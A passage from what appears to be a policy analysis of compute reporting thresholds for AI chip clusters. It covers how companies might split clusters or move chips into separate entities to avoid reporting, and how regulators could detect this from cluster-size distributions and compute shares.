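A common objection to reporting thresholds is that companies will arrange their chips to stay below them. The published share might then look high because all the remaining large clusters were reported, while a growing amount of compute sat in clusters just below the threshold. Dewar and colleagues warn of a related problem when they advise planners to prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent. Their examples of misleading signs include false messages from a military opponent and a buyer's claim that an offer is final. A company that splits a cluster for legal reasons could also mislead a regulator.

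How easily a company could do this depends on the threshold. To keep every cluster below 758 H100e, the lowest US threshold, Google would have to divide its 5 million H100e into about 6,600 separate clusters, which would make them nearly useless for training large models. To stay below 100,000 H100e, roughly the 10^20 threshold, it would need only about 50. Each cluster could still train a fairly large model, and splitting will become less of a disadvantage if developers get better at training across several sites. The objection is therefore strong against the 10^20 threshold but weak against a threshold of 1,000 H100e.

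The specification proposed here avoids part of the problem because it has no threshold and counts all the compute a company controls, however the company arranges it. The world total should also come from chip sales, not companies' reports. If the observed compute and the total both came from the reports, compute that disappeared from the reports would lower both figures, and the share could stay the same.

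Regulators could also look for signs that companies are keeping clusters just below the threshold. If there were 30 clusters with 900 to 1,000 H100e and only five with 1,000 to 1,100, the difference would be hard to explain without a threshold at 1,000. This test needs many clusters, so it wouldn't work near 100,000 H100e, where researchers know of only a few dozen sites at most. For a high threshold, regulators would learn more by comparing the share of compute above the threshold with the share that the same companies own in total. The two should move closer together as clusters grow. If they moved apart while the companies kept buying chips at the same rate, regulators would have a good reason to ask how the companies were connecting those chips.

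Counting a company's total holdings creates a different incentive, to put chips in a separate company. Joint ventures for financing data centers already exist, so regulators couldn't treat every new one as an attempt to avoid reporting. A rule based on control would cover many of them, but someone would have to read the contracts to determine who has control, because satellite images and sales data can't show that.
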